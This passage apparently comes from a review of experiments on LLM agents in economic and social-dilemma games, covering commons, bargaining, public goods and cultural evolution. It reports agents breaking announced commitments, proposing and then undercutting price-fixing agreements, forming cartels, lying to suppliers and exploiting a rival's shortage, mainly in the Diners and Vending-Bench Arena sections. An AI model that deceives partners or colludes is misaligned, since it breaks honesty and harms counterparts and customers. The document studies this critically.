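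Habit better explains Llama's behaviour in these rounds. In groups of five copies of itself, Llama usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. It behaved similarly among the Claude agents, where it announced the expensive dish about 80% of the time but ordered it only 48% of the time. The habit works well when everyone shares it but lowers Llama's payoff when nobody else does. An agent maximising its payoff should have dropped the habit after a few rounds in which no one else ordered cheaply, but the gap between what Llama announced and what it ordered lasted for all ten rounds.

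### Did GPT and Claude adapt to Llama?

Claude and GPT also ordered the expensive dish when dining with copies of themselves, so their ordering it with a lone Llama is no evidence that they noticed its weakness. They seem to have pursued their own payoffs regardless of who their partners were, while Llama made mistakes. Their orders are also weak evidence about their concern for others. An expensive order raises the diner's payoff by 3.8 and lowers the others' combined payoff by 4.8, so a diner could give the others' payoffs up to 0.79 times the weight of its own and still order it, even without an instruction to maximise its own payout.

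GPT did change its play when it was the only GPT agent among four Llamas, but it didn't consistently take advantage of them. When it announced first, it ordered the cheap dish about two thirds of the time, which it never did with copies of itself. When it announced last, it always ordered the expensive dish. The order of announcements shouldn't matter this much, because every agent hears all of them before choosing. Each condition had only 20 games of ten rounds, and the rounds within a game aren't independent.

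There is some evidence of deliberate deception. When GPT agents played the Diners game with their own copies, they broke 96.7% of their announcements, nearly always after planning privately to do so. But these agents were deceiving equals rather than weaker partners. The planning prompt also had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

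Another result has no simple explanation. When two Llama agents joined three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned more, 4.38 against 1.53. Those payoffs imply that the GPT agents ordered the cheap dish about 90% of the time, far more often than in any other group.

### Why the gap was smaller in other games

Shi and colleagues argue that misplaced trust is harmful only when it transfers payoff directly to the agents who break their word. In the Weakest Link game, for example, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so an agent that promises high effort and then slacks also reduces its own reward. Gaps in that game were below 0.40.

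The explanation is different for the public goods game, where payoff gaps never exceeded 0.45 because the models contributed similar amounts. The rules allowed larger gaps. A player who contributes all 5 tokens loses 3.5 and gives each of the others 1.5, a transfer much like the one in the Diners game. Everyone receives the same share of the pool, so the payoff gap between two players is the difference between their contributions. A lone Llama that announced first among Claude agents contributed about 0.4 tokens more than they did.

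In the El Farol game, five agents each decide whether to go to a bar. Those who go earn 10 each if at most two turn up and lose 5 each otherwise, while those who stay at home earn nothing. Shi and colleagues describe the payoff gaps in this game as small, but their full results include some of the largest in the experiment. When one Claude agent played with four Llamas and announced last, it earned 8.55 and the Llamas earned 0.04 each. The Llamas nearly always stayed at home, so Claude had the bar to itself. Claude took nothing from them, and one of them could have joined it and earned 10 as well, so a large payoff gap can exist without exploitation.

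### Bargaining over a fixed sum

Negotiation gives a skilled player more chances to gain an advantage, because every offer can be used to push for a better deal. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had six models bargain with each other: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In one paper's multi-turn ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. The two can negotiate over several turns, but neither gets anything if they fail to agree. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of 83.35 as proposer against GPT-4.1 mini, but the paper doesn't state the total, so the share it kept can't be calculated.

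Ríos and colleagues describe such results as stronger models exploiting weaker ones. However, Gemini earned more than other proposers in general, not just against GPT-4.1 mini, which suggests that it bargains hard consistently. The experiment didn't test whether Gemini became tougher when it faced a weak opponent. Accepting a small share isn't necessarily a mistake, because the alternative may be nothing. If GPT-4.1 mini made a mistake, it was failing to negotiate for more before it accepted.

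As in the dictator game, the split is a poor measure of concern for others, because a proposer keeps as much as it can whenever it gives the responder's payoff a weight below 1.

A separate buyer-seller game suggests how a model can win without studying its opponent. The item was worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer, so the two had a gain of 20 to divide. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles, GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at selling but bad at buying.

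In 100 further games between copies of the same model, the seller's opening price largely determined the final price. The rank correlation was 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1 would mean that a higher opening price always led to a higher final price). A seller that habitually opens high will therefore earn more from any buyer that anchors on the first number it sees. The opening prices don't look carefully calculated, since they clustered at round figures such as 50 regardless of what the item had cost the seller.

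Weaker agents cause some of their own losses in negotiation. Ríos and colleagues cite a study of simulated consumer markets by Zhu and colleagues, in which parties with less capable models did worse. Some agents in that study ignored their users' budget limits.

### A year of selling drinks

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, runs a longer competition with a fixed end date. In the single-player version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine for one simulated year and is scored on the money it has at the end. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email each other, so they can make and break agreements.

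The July 2026 round matched GPT-5.6 Sol with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the agents wrote to each other under pseudonyms. They knew their rivals were AIs but not which models, so none could have targeted a rival because of its reputation.

According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller. A fixed end date doesn't explain why Sol broke the agreement, because Sol didn't wait for the end of the year.

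Sol proposed the agreement it then broke, so in that sense at least, it used its rivals' trust deliberately. But it made the same offer to both rivals, so this isn't evidence that it singled out the weaker one. The agreement was also price-fixing, which helps sellers at customers' expense, so an agent that breaks it cheats its partners but gives customers a lower price.

Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3, according to TechFeed, a Japanese news site that summarised the press reports. Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, while both rivals undercut Kimi K3. Kimi K3 probably lost sales as a result, but the count doesn't show how much money it lost to broken agreements.

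### Recognising a rival's weakness

The best evidence of deliberate exploitation comes from an earlier Arena run, in which Claude Opus 4.6 competed with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2, under the name Owen Johnson, ran out of stock. Claude World quotes Opus 4.6's response: "Owen needs stock badly. I can profit from this!" Opus 4.6 then sold goods to GPT-5.2 at markups of 22% to 75%.

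Here Opus 4.6 identified a rival's weakness, wrote that it could profit from it, and acted on it. GPT-5.2 may still have been better off buying than leaving its machine empty. A stronger test would compare these prices with what Opus 4.6 charged, or would have charged, a fully stocked rival.

A later model, Claude Fable 5, planned to make a previously independent competitor depend on it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes its plan to turn the competitor into a wholesale customer whose prices it could dictate, which Fable 5 called "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In the Arena, Fable 5 was also the only model to propose price-fixing when it played against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

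Such tactics don't increase with every new model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less than its predecessors and showed no sign of their deceptive tactics, though it also earned less. But a model can win without deception. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cites Andon Labs' results and says that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers. Altman has an interest in that comparison, since OpenAI makes GPT-5.5.

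These incidents show that the models can behave this way, but not how often they do, because reports of long simulations pick out the most striking moments. The models were also pursuing a high final balance and knew they were in a simulation, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. They may behave more honestly outside a simulation, just as a person who bluffs at poker may be honest at work. Andon Labs' co-founder replies that nobody has established whether models separate games from reality as reliably as people do.

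Developers' own tests can give different results. TechFeed notes that Anthropic, when it released Opus 5, reported that it had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among the company's recent models. Days later, Andon Labs published the results with the 11 broken agreements. Both findings can be correct, because Anthropic used standard audit scenarios, whereas the Arena rewards a model for outselling rivals that may believe its promises.

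## Do agents conserve a shared resource when all have equal power?

Agents with equal power and skill can still ruin a shared resource if each takes too much. The best-known test of this is GovSim, a common-pool resource game that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Doing well in it requires foresight but not concern for the other players.

### A month in GovSim

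In the fishery setting, five copies of the same model play fishermen who share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month has three steps:

1. Each agent privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and the software carries out all five choices at once. If the agents ask for more fish than there are, it hands them out at random.
2. A moderator announces what everyone caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat.
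3. The remaining fish double in number, up to 100 tons.

If fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses and nobody can catch anything more. Otherwise the run stops after twelve months.

In the pasture setting, shepherds choose how many flocks to graze on shared grass. In the pollution setting, factory owners choose how many pallets of widgets to make, and each pallet pollutes 1% of a river. Grass and clean water double in the same way as the fish. In all three settings, when the resource is full, the group can take 50 units a month without shrinking it, or 10 per agent.

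### Why a selfish agent also leaves fish in the lake

Suppose the lake is full and the other four agents take 10 tons each. If the fifth agent takes 11, only 49 tons remain, and the next month starts with 98. To refill the lake, the agent then has to cut its own catch to 8, so it loses 2 tons a month after gaining 1.

An agent could take all 60 tons that the others leave, but then nothing would remain to catch. Taking a steady 10 tons a month yields as much in six months and more after that. If the game continues each month with probability δ, steady fishing has an expected total catch of 10 / (1 − δ) tons, so a selfish agent should conserve if δ is at least 5/6.

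This only holds if the agent expects the others to hold back too. If it expects them to empty the lake, it should catch what it can first.

The fishery and pasture prompts include an instruction to pursue long-run income and don't mention a final month, which would also change the agents' incentives. Even in a known final month, restraint would reveal little about an agent's concern for others, because if the others are taking 10 tons each, nobody benefits from the fish it leaves behind. In SovSim, by contrast, the players share whatever the king doesn't take.

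### Which models kept the resource alive

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each setting. The table gives the percentage of runs that lasted twelve months and includes only models with at least one such run.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Qwen 110B | 40 | 0 | 20 |
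| GPT-4 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The other models, including GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B, never kept the resource going for the full year. Most of them emptied it in the first month, before the agents had a chance to talk.

GPT-4 Turbo survived every fishery run and no pasture run, although the two settings have the same payoffs. An agent with any fixed level of concern for the others should behave the same way in both. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier to understand because its agents only have to track fish, while shepherds have to relate sheep to grass.

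GPT-4o's success in the fishery was also limited, because each agent caught about 71 tons over the year when it could have caught 120. The fish stock can't grow beyond 100 tons, so most of that extra restraint reduced the agents' catch without leaving more fish for anyone else.

Separate tests also point to a lack of understanding. When Piatti and colleagues asked models how much they would harvest without a group to discuss it with, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Scores on this test accounted for 92% of the variation between models in how long the resource survived. More capable models probably do better at both tasks for many reasons, so the correlation doesn't prove that one skill causes the other.

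### What talking and one extra sentence changed

When Piatti and colleagues removed the group chat from the game for the four models that survived most often, overuse of the resource rose by 22%. In most of the conversations they analysed, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable amount. The agents mostly negotiated or shared information, and used only about 1% of their messages to make excuses for overuse or punish it.

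Such agreements offered limited protection against an agent that didn't share the group's goal. Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents and told it to make money without caring whether any fish were left. The survival rate across the three settings fell from 53% to 33%, and the catches became less equal.

A single extra sentence had a much larger effect, making the resource last four months longer on average. It stated that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a specified amount, which is 10 when the resource is full. Piatti and colleagues call this universalisation, after the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. With this sentence, Claude 3 Haiku went from collapsing in the first month of every fishery run to surviving all of them. Llama 3 70B did the same in the fishery and pollution settings, but still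 collapsed in the first month in the pasture.

Despite its name, the sentence may work by supplying a number rather than by prompting moral reasoning. When given the sentence, GPT-4o's fishermen caught 117 tons each instead of 71. Learning the sustainable amount would explain that increase, whereas a moral appeal for restraint would not. *Theory of Scene* (2026) leaves the sentence out of its GovSim runs because the sentence gives agents reasoning that they should produce themselves.

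### Newer models, and a house full of trash

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, running most models three times. The fishery again lasted all twelve months with GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, but collapsed within two months with GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and the Llama models. Among the models they added, DeepSeek-V3 caught almost exactly the maximum sustainable amount, but GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen2.5 models failed to sustain the fishery.

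GPT-4o-mini's agents took 20 tons each in the first month, dividing the whole lake equally. With the universalisation sentence, they took 10 tons each every month. Evidently, they would limit their catch once given the sustainable amount.

GPT-4o-mini could also learn this from other agents. When one GPT-4o-mini joined four copies of DeepSeek-V3, it overfished at first and then agreed to a 10-ton limit that a DeepSeek agent proposed. Those groups survived the full year. With three GPT-4o-minis and two DeepSeeks, the fish stock collapsed in the first month, before the GPT-4o-minis could apply the advice.

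Curvo and colleagues also tested a reversed version of the game, in which the agents share a house and have to remove trash before it makes the house unlivable. GPT-4o-mini and most of the Llama models now lasted twelve months, even though the mathematics was the same and the agents had to give something up to remove trash. Some groups discussed taking turns, as people do with chores.

Curvo and colleagues suggest loss aversion, the tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to achieve a gain, as an explanation. It may also matter that carelessly choosing a large number does harm when catching fish but helps when removing trash. Either way, these models' failure in the fishery doesn't show that they are generally unwilling to do their share.

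Newer models may largely avoid this kind of failure. In SovSim, groups of agents with equal power nearly always sustained the shared resource, though under a different payoff rule.

### When the prompt describes the agents' relationships

A selfish agent's best catch depends on what it expects from the others, so a prompt that changes those expectations could change its behavior. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) prompted agents in GovSim's fishery with descriptions of their relationships with each other, without changing the rules or payoffs. The descriptions covered how favorably the agents regarded each other, how much they trusted each other's statements, or how they responded to each other's proposals. The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

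Shen and colleagues scored each run mainly on survival and overuse. In groups of three, fully positive descriptions produced clearly better scores than fully negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. In the other two, both involving Qwen, the direction of the effect was uncertain.

Positive descriptions helped much less reliably, however, when compared with a prompt that didn't mention relationships. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 stayed close to its original score. Llama 3.3 70B improved greatly in some conditions, while GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen did better in some and worse in others.

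Concern for friends could explain why positive descriptions led to better results than negative ones, but so could the expectation that friends will limit what they take and enemies won't. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, because each description applied in both directions and every agent saw all of them, so a friendly agent also knew that the others were friendly towards it.

Describing the relationships as neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons with leaving them undescribed. The models may treat their partners as friendlier than neutral by default, or the added text may distract them from the fishing task.

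### When contributing really costs something

In a public goods game, a selfish agent may cooperate less if it understands the consequences. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven copies of one model play this kind of game for 15 rounds. Each agent got 20 tokens a round and decided how many to contribute. The software multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally.

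If all seven agents are in the same group, each token contributed returns about 0.23 to every agent. The contributor loses 0.77 and the other six gain 1.37 in total. Ignoring any effect on later rounds, an agent should contribute only if it weights the others' payoffs at least 0.56 times as much as its own.

Before contributing, each agent also chooses between a group without sanctions and one whose members can spend tokens from a separate budget to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on punishment takes three from its target. Agents can't talk, and the software reshuffles their names every round, so none can build a personal reputation. The prompt doesn't state a goal.

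The table gives the average contribution, the share of choices in which an agent contributed 5 tokens or fewer, and how often agents joined the group with sanctions.

| Model | Contribution out of 20 | Free-riding | Joined group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
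| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

In the human experiment that this one is modelled on, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average and used punishment more than rewards. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama almost never punished anyone, so actual punishment can't explain why they contributed so much, though the possibility of it might have influenced them.

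Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models less cooperative, but their comparison is better evidence about the particular models they tested than about reasoning in general. The reasoning models all contributed less on average than the others, but they were also trained differently. In o3-mini, the only model tested at several levels of reasoning, average contributions rose with more reasoning, although the highest level also produced the most free-riding.

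Still, a selfish agent should free-ride if it expects no punishment and no response from the others. So better calculation can lead the same selfish agent to conserve fish in GovSim and keep its tokens here.

### A shared target and a possible catastrophe

Varying the risk of loss in a game can show whether agents contribute because contributing helps anyone. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) used a game with an adjustable risk in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Six players, who know the game lasts ten rounds, start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 per round. If the group contributes less than 120 units in total, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p.

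If everyone contributes a fair share of 20, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p. Reaching the target therefore gives a higher average payoff than contributing nothing only if p is above one half. At p = 0, any contribution is wasted, because no catastrophe can happen and nobody receives the contributions.

In self-play, GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed about 20 at every risk level above zero. Grok 4.20 contributed far more. People who played the same game in an earlier experiment responded to the risk. Half of their groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

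The basic prompt used the term "climate account" and included a statement that the group must reach the target, but it didn't give the players a goal. Neutral wording made little difference for most models. Huynh and colleagues then added a sentence saying that only the player's own final payoff mattered. The next table shows average contributions.

| Model | No risk, basic prompt | No risk, own payoff only | 10% risk, own payoff only | 90% risk, own payoff only |
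|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

In the first column, four models gave up units even though this helped no one, which is strong evidence that concern does not explain these contributions. Three of the models' contributions are consistent with a habit of giving an equal share, but Grok 4.20 gave much more than that.

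Only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly adjusted to the size of the risk, and only when it had a selfish goal. Claude and Gemini could usually identify which strategy had the higher expected payoff at each risk level, yet they contributed the same amount at 10% risk as at 90%. Strong risk aversion could explain this, but it can't explain contributing when there is no risk.

Most models responded more to their partners than to risk. Huynh and colleagues paired each model with five programs that always contributed 0, 2 or 4. Partner type explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. Risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%. Claude and Gemini almost entirely stopped contributing once further contributions could no longer affect the outcome. Qwen and Grok kept contributing, perhaps because the prompt didn't show the running total and they miscalculated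 it.

Qwen agents also changed their behavior at the end, against their own interests. In self-play, they usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Only 2% of their groups reached the target, and every failed group would have reached it if its agents had repeated their ninth-round contributions in the tenth. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but only 11 of 30 groups did when a single Qwen agent joined five Gemini agents.

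If the group needs Qwen's last 2 units and the others contribute theirs, Qwen is certain to keep 20 units if it contributes, whereas refusing leaves it with 22 and a chance p of losing everything. Even a selfish player should therefore contribute once p exceeds 1/11. Qwen skipped the last contribution about as often when the group needed it as when it didn't, so it seems to have responded to which round it was rather than to what it could lose.

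### Poor foresight or unwillingness to pay?

An agent's failure reflects poor foresight when restraint would have served its own goal, as in most of GovSim's early collapses and Qwen's last-round mistake. Unwillingness to sacrifice is a better explanation when contributing would have helped the others at the agent's expense. The free-riding of o1-mini and o1-preview fits this explanation, but their prompt gave no goal, so they may have inferred that they should earn as much as possible.

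*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) compares how much agents take from a shared resource with two calculated baselines, a path that a planner could sustain and what players would take if they didn't cooperate at all. If agents drain the resource faster than selfish players would, selfishness alone can't be the reason.

Agents can also overload a shared resource when each is trying to avoid it, because agents that reason in the same way from the same history tend to make the same choice at the same time. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents decide each round whether to request a unit of a limited resource. If three agents compete for one unit and each requests it at random a third of the time, they overload the system in 26% of rounds. Groups of larger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds across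 the experiment, compared with 53.8% for smaller models. The two sets of runs also differed in other ways, so model size may not be the cause of that gap.

A lack of foresight is hardest to distinguish from unwillingness to sacrifice when agents make their own rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), GovSim agents could write harvest laws as short programs and vote on them. They wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but then voted those laws down. Longer reasoning helped somewhat, which suggests that agents cast some of these votes because they hadn't thought through the consequences, not because they were unwilling to make the sacrifice.

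## Does cooperation last when successful strategies are copied across generations?

People are likely to keep the agents that earn them the most and replace the rest, so a cooperative agent may disappear over time if its users do better with another. Payne and Alloui-Cros included a small version of this process in their tournaments by giving successful types more copies. Other experiments run the process for longer, or let new agents read successful strategies and write their own.

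### The donor game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had twelve copies of one model play a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In every round, the agents pair up, and one agent in each pair may give the other any part of its units. The recipient gets double the gift. Everyone then changes partners and switches roles.

After twelve rounds, the richer half of the agents survive, and six newcomers replace the others. Each newcomer reads the survivors' strategies and scores, then modifies those strategies to write its own. The process runs for ten generations.

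If everyone always gives everything, each pair's 20 units become 30 in the first round, all held by the recipient. The recipients then give those 30 away, and their partners receive 60. The total doubles in each of the eleven rounds after the first, so half the agents finish with 30 × 2¹¹ = 61,440 units and the other half with nothing. The average is 30,720. (Vallinder and Hughes ran each game twice, so that every agent was a recipient in the last round once.)

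Holdings grow exponentially, so small differences in generosity have large effects on final holdings. Under the same rules, agents who always give half of what they hold finish with an average of about 394 units, compared with about 5,400 for agents who always give four fifths.

Giving can benefit an agent through indirect reciprocity, which means helping someone because others will see it and help you later. Each donor sees what percentage the recipient gave in the previous round. It also sees what the agent who got that gift had given the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

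Suppose an agent with 100 units gives 60% instead of 50%, so it gives up 10 more units. If its next donor also has 100 units and matches the percentage, the agent receives 120 units instead of 100, because donations are doubled. The agent recovers the extra units it gave as long as donors raise their percentage by at least half as much as it did.

Vallinder and Hughes say they rule out direct repayment by never pairing the same two agents twice. This can't be strictly true if roles alternate, because an agent that gives in odd rounds can only meet the six that give in even rounds, and there are twelve rounds. Direct repayment would still be difficult, because the prompt doesn't list an agent's own past partners.

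The prompts also don't include the number of rounds, so this experiment doesn't test a known endpoint. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* describes the experiment as a finite game in which cooperation isn't an equilibrium, but that argument requires players who know which round is the last. One late strategy by Claude 3.5 Sonnet did mention the end of the game, but it called for larger gifts in the final 14% of rounds, when a selfish player would give less.

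### What happened over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Claude developed substantial cooperation in three of its five runs. Gemini gained little overall, and some of its runs improved for a while and then collapsed. GPT-4o started with little cooperation, which declined further in all five runs.

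In Claude's three successful runs, the first generation gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their holdings, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failed runs. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population needs a minimum level of initial generosity. Five runs are too few to establish that, because even if initial generosity made no difference, the three most generous runs would be the three successful ones one time in ten.

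In another version, donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's average holdings rose, Gemini's fell substantially and GPT-4o's changed little. Gemini's agents used punishment in 14.29% of encounters, which destroyed a lot of wealth. Claude's agents used it in only 0.06%, or about four of the 7,200 encounters across the five runs, so actual punishment can hardly explain Claude's improvement. The threat of punishment might explain it, since the prompt warned agents that others could punish them. The improvement could also be due to chance, because results varied so much between runs.

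Shortening the record to a single gift weakened the rise in cooperation for Claude and eliminated it for Gemini. A donor that refuses to help a stingy recipient looks stingy to anyone who sees only the refusal. With a longer record, the next donor can see that the recipient had given little and that the refusal was justified. The longer record may also help by showing agents how generous the population is.

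### Selection or generous rewriting?

Cooperation could rise across generations because generous agents survive more often, or because newcomers tend to write more generous strategies than the ones they read. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their experiment can't rule out the second explanation.

Rewriting alone could have a large effect. If survival were random but each newcomer gave 8 percentage points more than the survivors, the average gift would still rise by 4 points per generation, because half the population is new each time. In Claude's best run, the average gift rose by 4.35% per generation.

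That run shows some signs of both processes. Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors, while GPT-4o's were often less so. In six generations, the Claude agents that survived also gave increasingly more than those that didn't, compared with two generations in GPT-4o's best run.

Choosing the survivors at random would show the effect of rewriting alone. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) included this kind of control, but its agents solved arithmetic problems and had no opportunity to cooperate. Each population contained 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their system prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, the model created a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

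In two markets, every answer earned 100 units. In the first, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the second, there was no penalty for wrong answers, but each token of output cost 1 unit. A third condition had no payments, and the software removed two agents at random in each round. The table shows averages from ten runs of each condition.

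| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens, round 1 | Tokens, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the control, which removed agents at random. This was about half the rise in the accuracy market, which punished mistakes. The control's rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but it suggests that rewriting can produce a trend that looks like adaptation. The control may overstate this effect because it replaced two agents per round, while the accuracy market replaced an average of 0.74.

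Selection still had a clear effect. Final accuracy was significantly higher in the accuracy market than in the control. In the token market, accuracy and token use both fell well below the control, although rewriting seemed to push the other way. Token use rose in the accuracy market, but Pilgrim and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of selection from that of rewriting.

It remains unclear whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to make strategies in the donor game more generous. A tendency to make arithmetic prompts more thorough provides little evidence either way.

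### Copying strategies without rewriting them

Another way to avoid the problem is to have the models write all the strategies in advance. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. For each model and prompt style, they collected 25 strategies of each kind and had GPT-4o turn them into programs.

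They then simulated populations of twelve players. Each player has one of the three attitudes and draws a random strategy with that attitude for every 1,000-round match. After everyone has played everyone else, the software copies one player, favoring higher scorers, and the copy replaces a random player. This continues until all twelve have the same attitude. If attitude made no difference to scores, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share of the population.

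Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over, as a range across the models and prompt styles in each study. In the versions with errors, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

| Aggressive players at the start | Expected by chance | Older models | Newer models | Older models, with errors | Newer models, with errors |
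|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 33% | 4–19% | 2–27% | 15–37% | 14–40% |
| 8 of 12 | 67% | 35–66% | 12–65% | 41–63% | 52–77% |

Without errors, aggressive strategies took over less often than their starting share would predict in every case, for both older and newer models. Most of the cooperative and neutral strategies from the older models started by cooperating and then roughly followed tit-for-tat, so they cooperated with each other in almost every round but retaliated against aggressive players.

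GPT-4o's aggressive strategies can win individual matches but do worse in the population. With the basic prompt, an aggressive strategy averaged 2.09 points a round against a cooperative one, which averaged 1.55. But two cooperative strategies earned 3.00 each when they met, while two aggressive ones earned 1.81 each.

Which attitude does better depends on how common each one is. Consider a population with only aggressive and cooperative players, and add up the average points per round from a player's eleven matches:

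| Aggressive players out of 12 | Aggressive player's total | Cooperative player's total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22.2 | 27.2 |
| 8 | 21.0 | 21.4 |
| 9 | 20.8 | 20.0 |

With eight aggressive players, the two attitudes do almost equally well. This fits the simulations that started with eight, where aggression took over in 66% of runs, almost exactly its starting share. With nine aggressive players, aggression does better.

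Aggressive strategies did better with errors in most cases. When each player's move has a 10% chance of being reversed, at least one move is reversed in 19% of rounds. Retaliatory strategies may then punish accidental defections, and Willis and colleagues suggest that errors also make deliberate defection harder to recognise. With errors and eight aggressive players at the start, the aggressive share rose above its starting level in three of the twelve combinations of newer model and prompt style, all involving a Gemini model.

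Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that a model's provider predicts the outcome better than its generation does, but the style of prompt mattered about as much. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies took over from a starting majority in 12% of error-free runs with the basic prompt and in 59% when the model first criticised and revised its strategies. Each newer model also converted its own strategies into code, so differences in coding may have contributed. The 500 runs in each condition all reused the same 25 strategies per attitude, so a new set from the same model might give different results.

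### Larger groups

Withholding cooperation to punish a defector hurts everyone in a large group, whereas in a two-player game it affects only the defector. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users whose agents played in groups of 4 or 64. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the agents' strategies in advance, with instructions to be either selfish or concerned for the collective.

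After each set of games, every user compared payoffs with another user chosen at random and could then copy that user's choice of model and instruction. The chance of copying was 50% when their payoffs were equal and rose to only 73% when the other user's payoff was higher by the largest possible amount. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations, with occasional random changes.

The next table shows the percentage of users with the collective instruction at the end. It also shows the group's total payoff, scaled from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best). In the threshold game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes.

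| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Payoff, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Payoff, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Threshold | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

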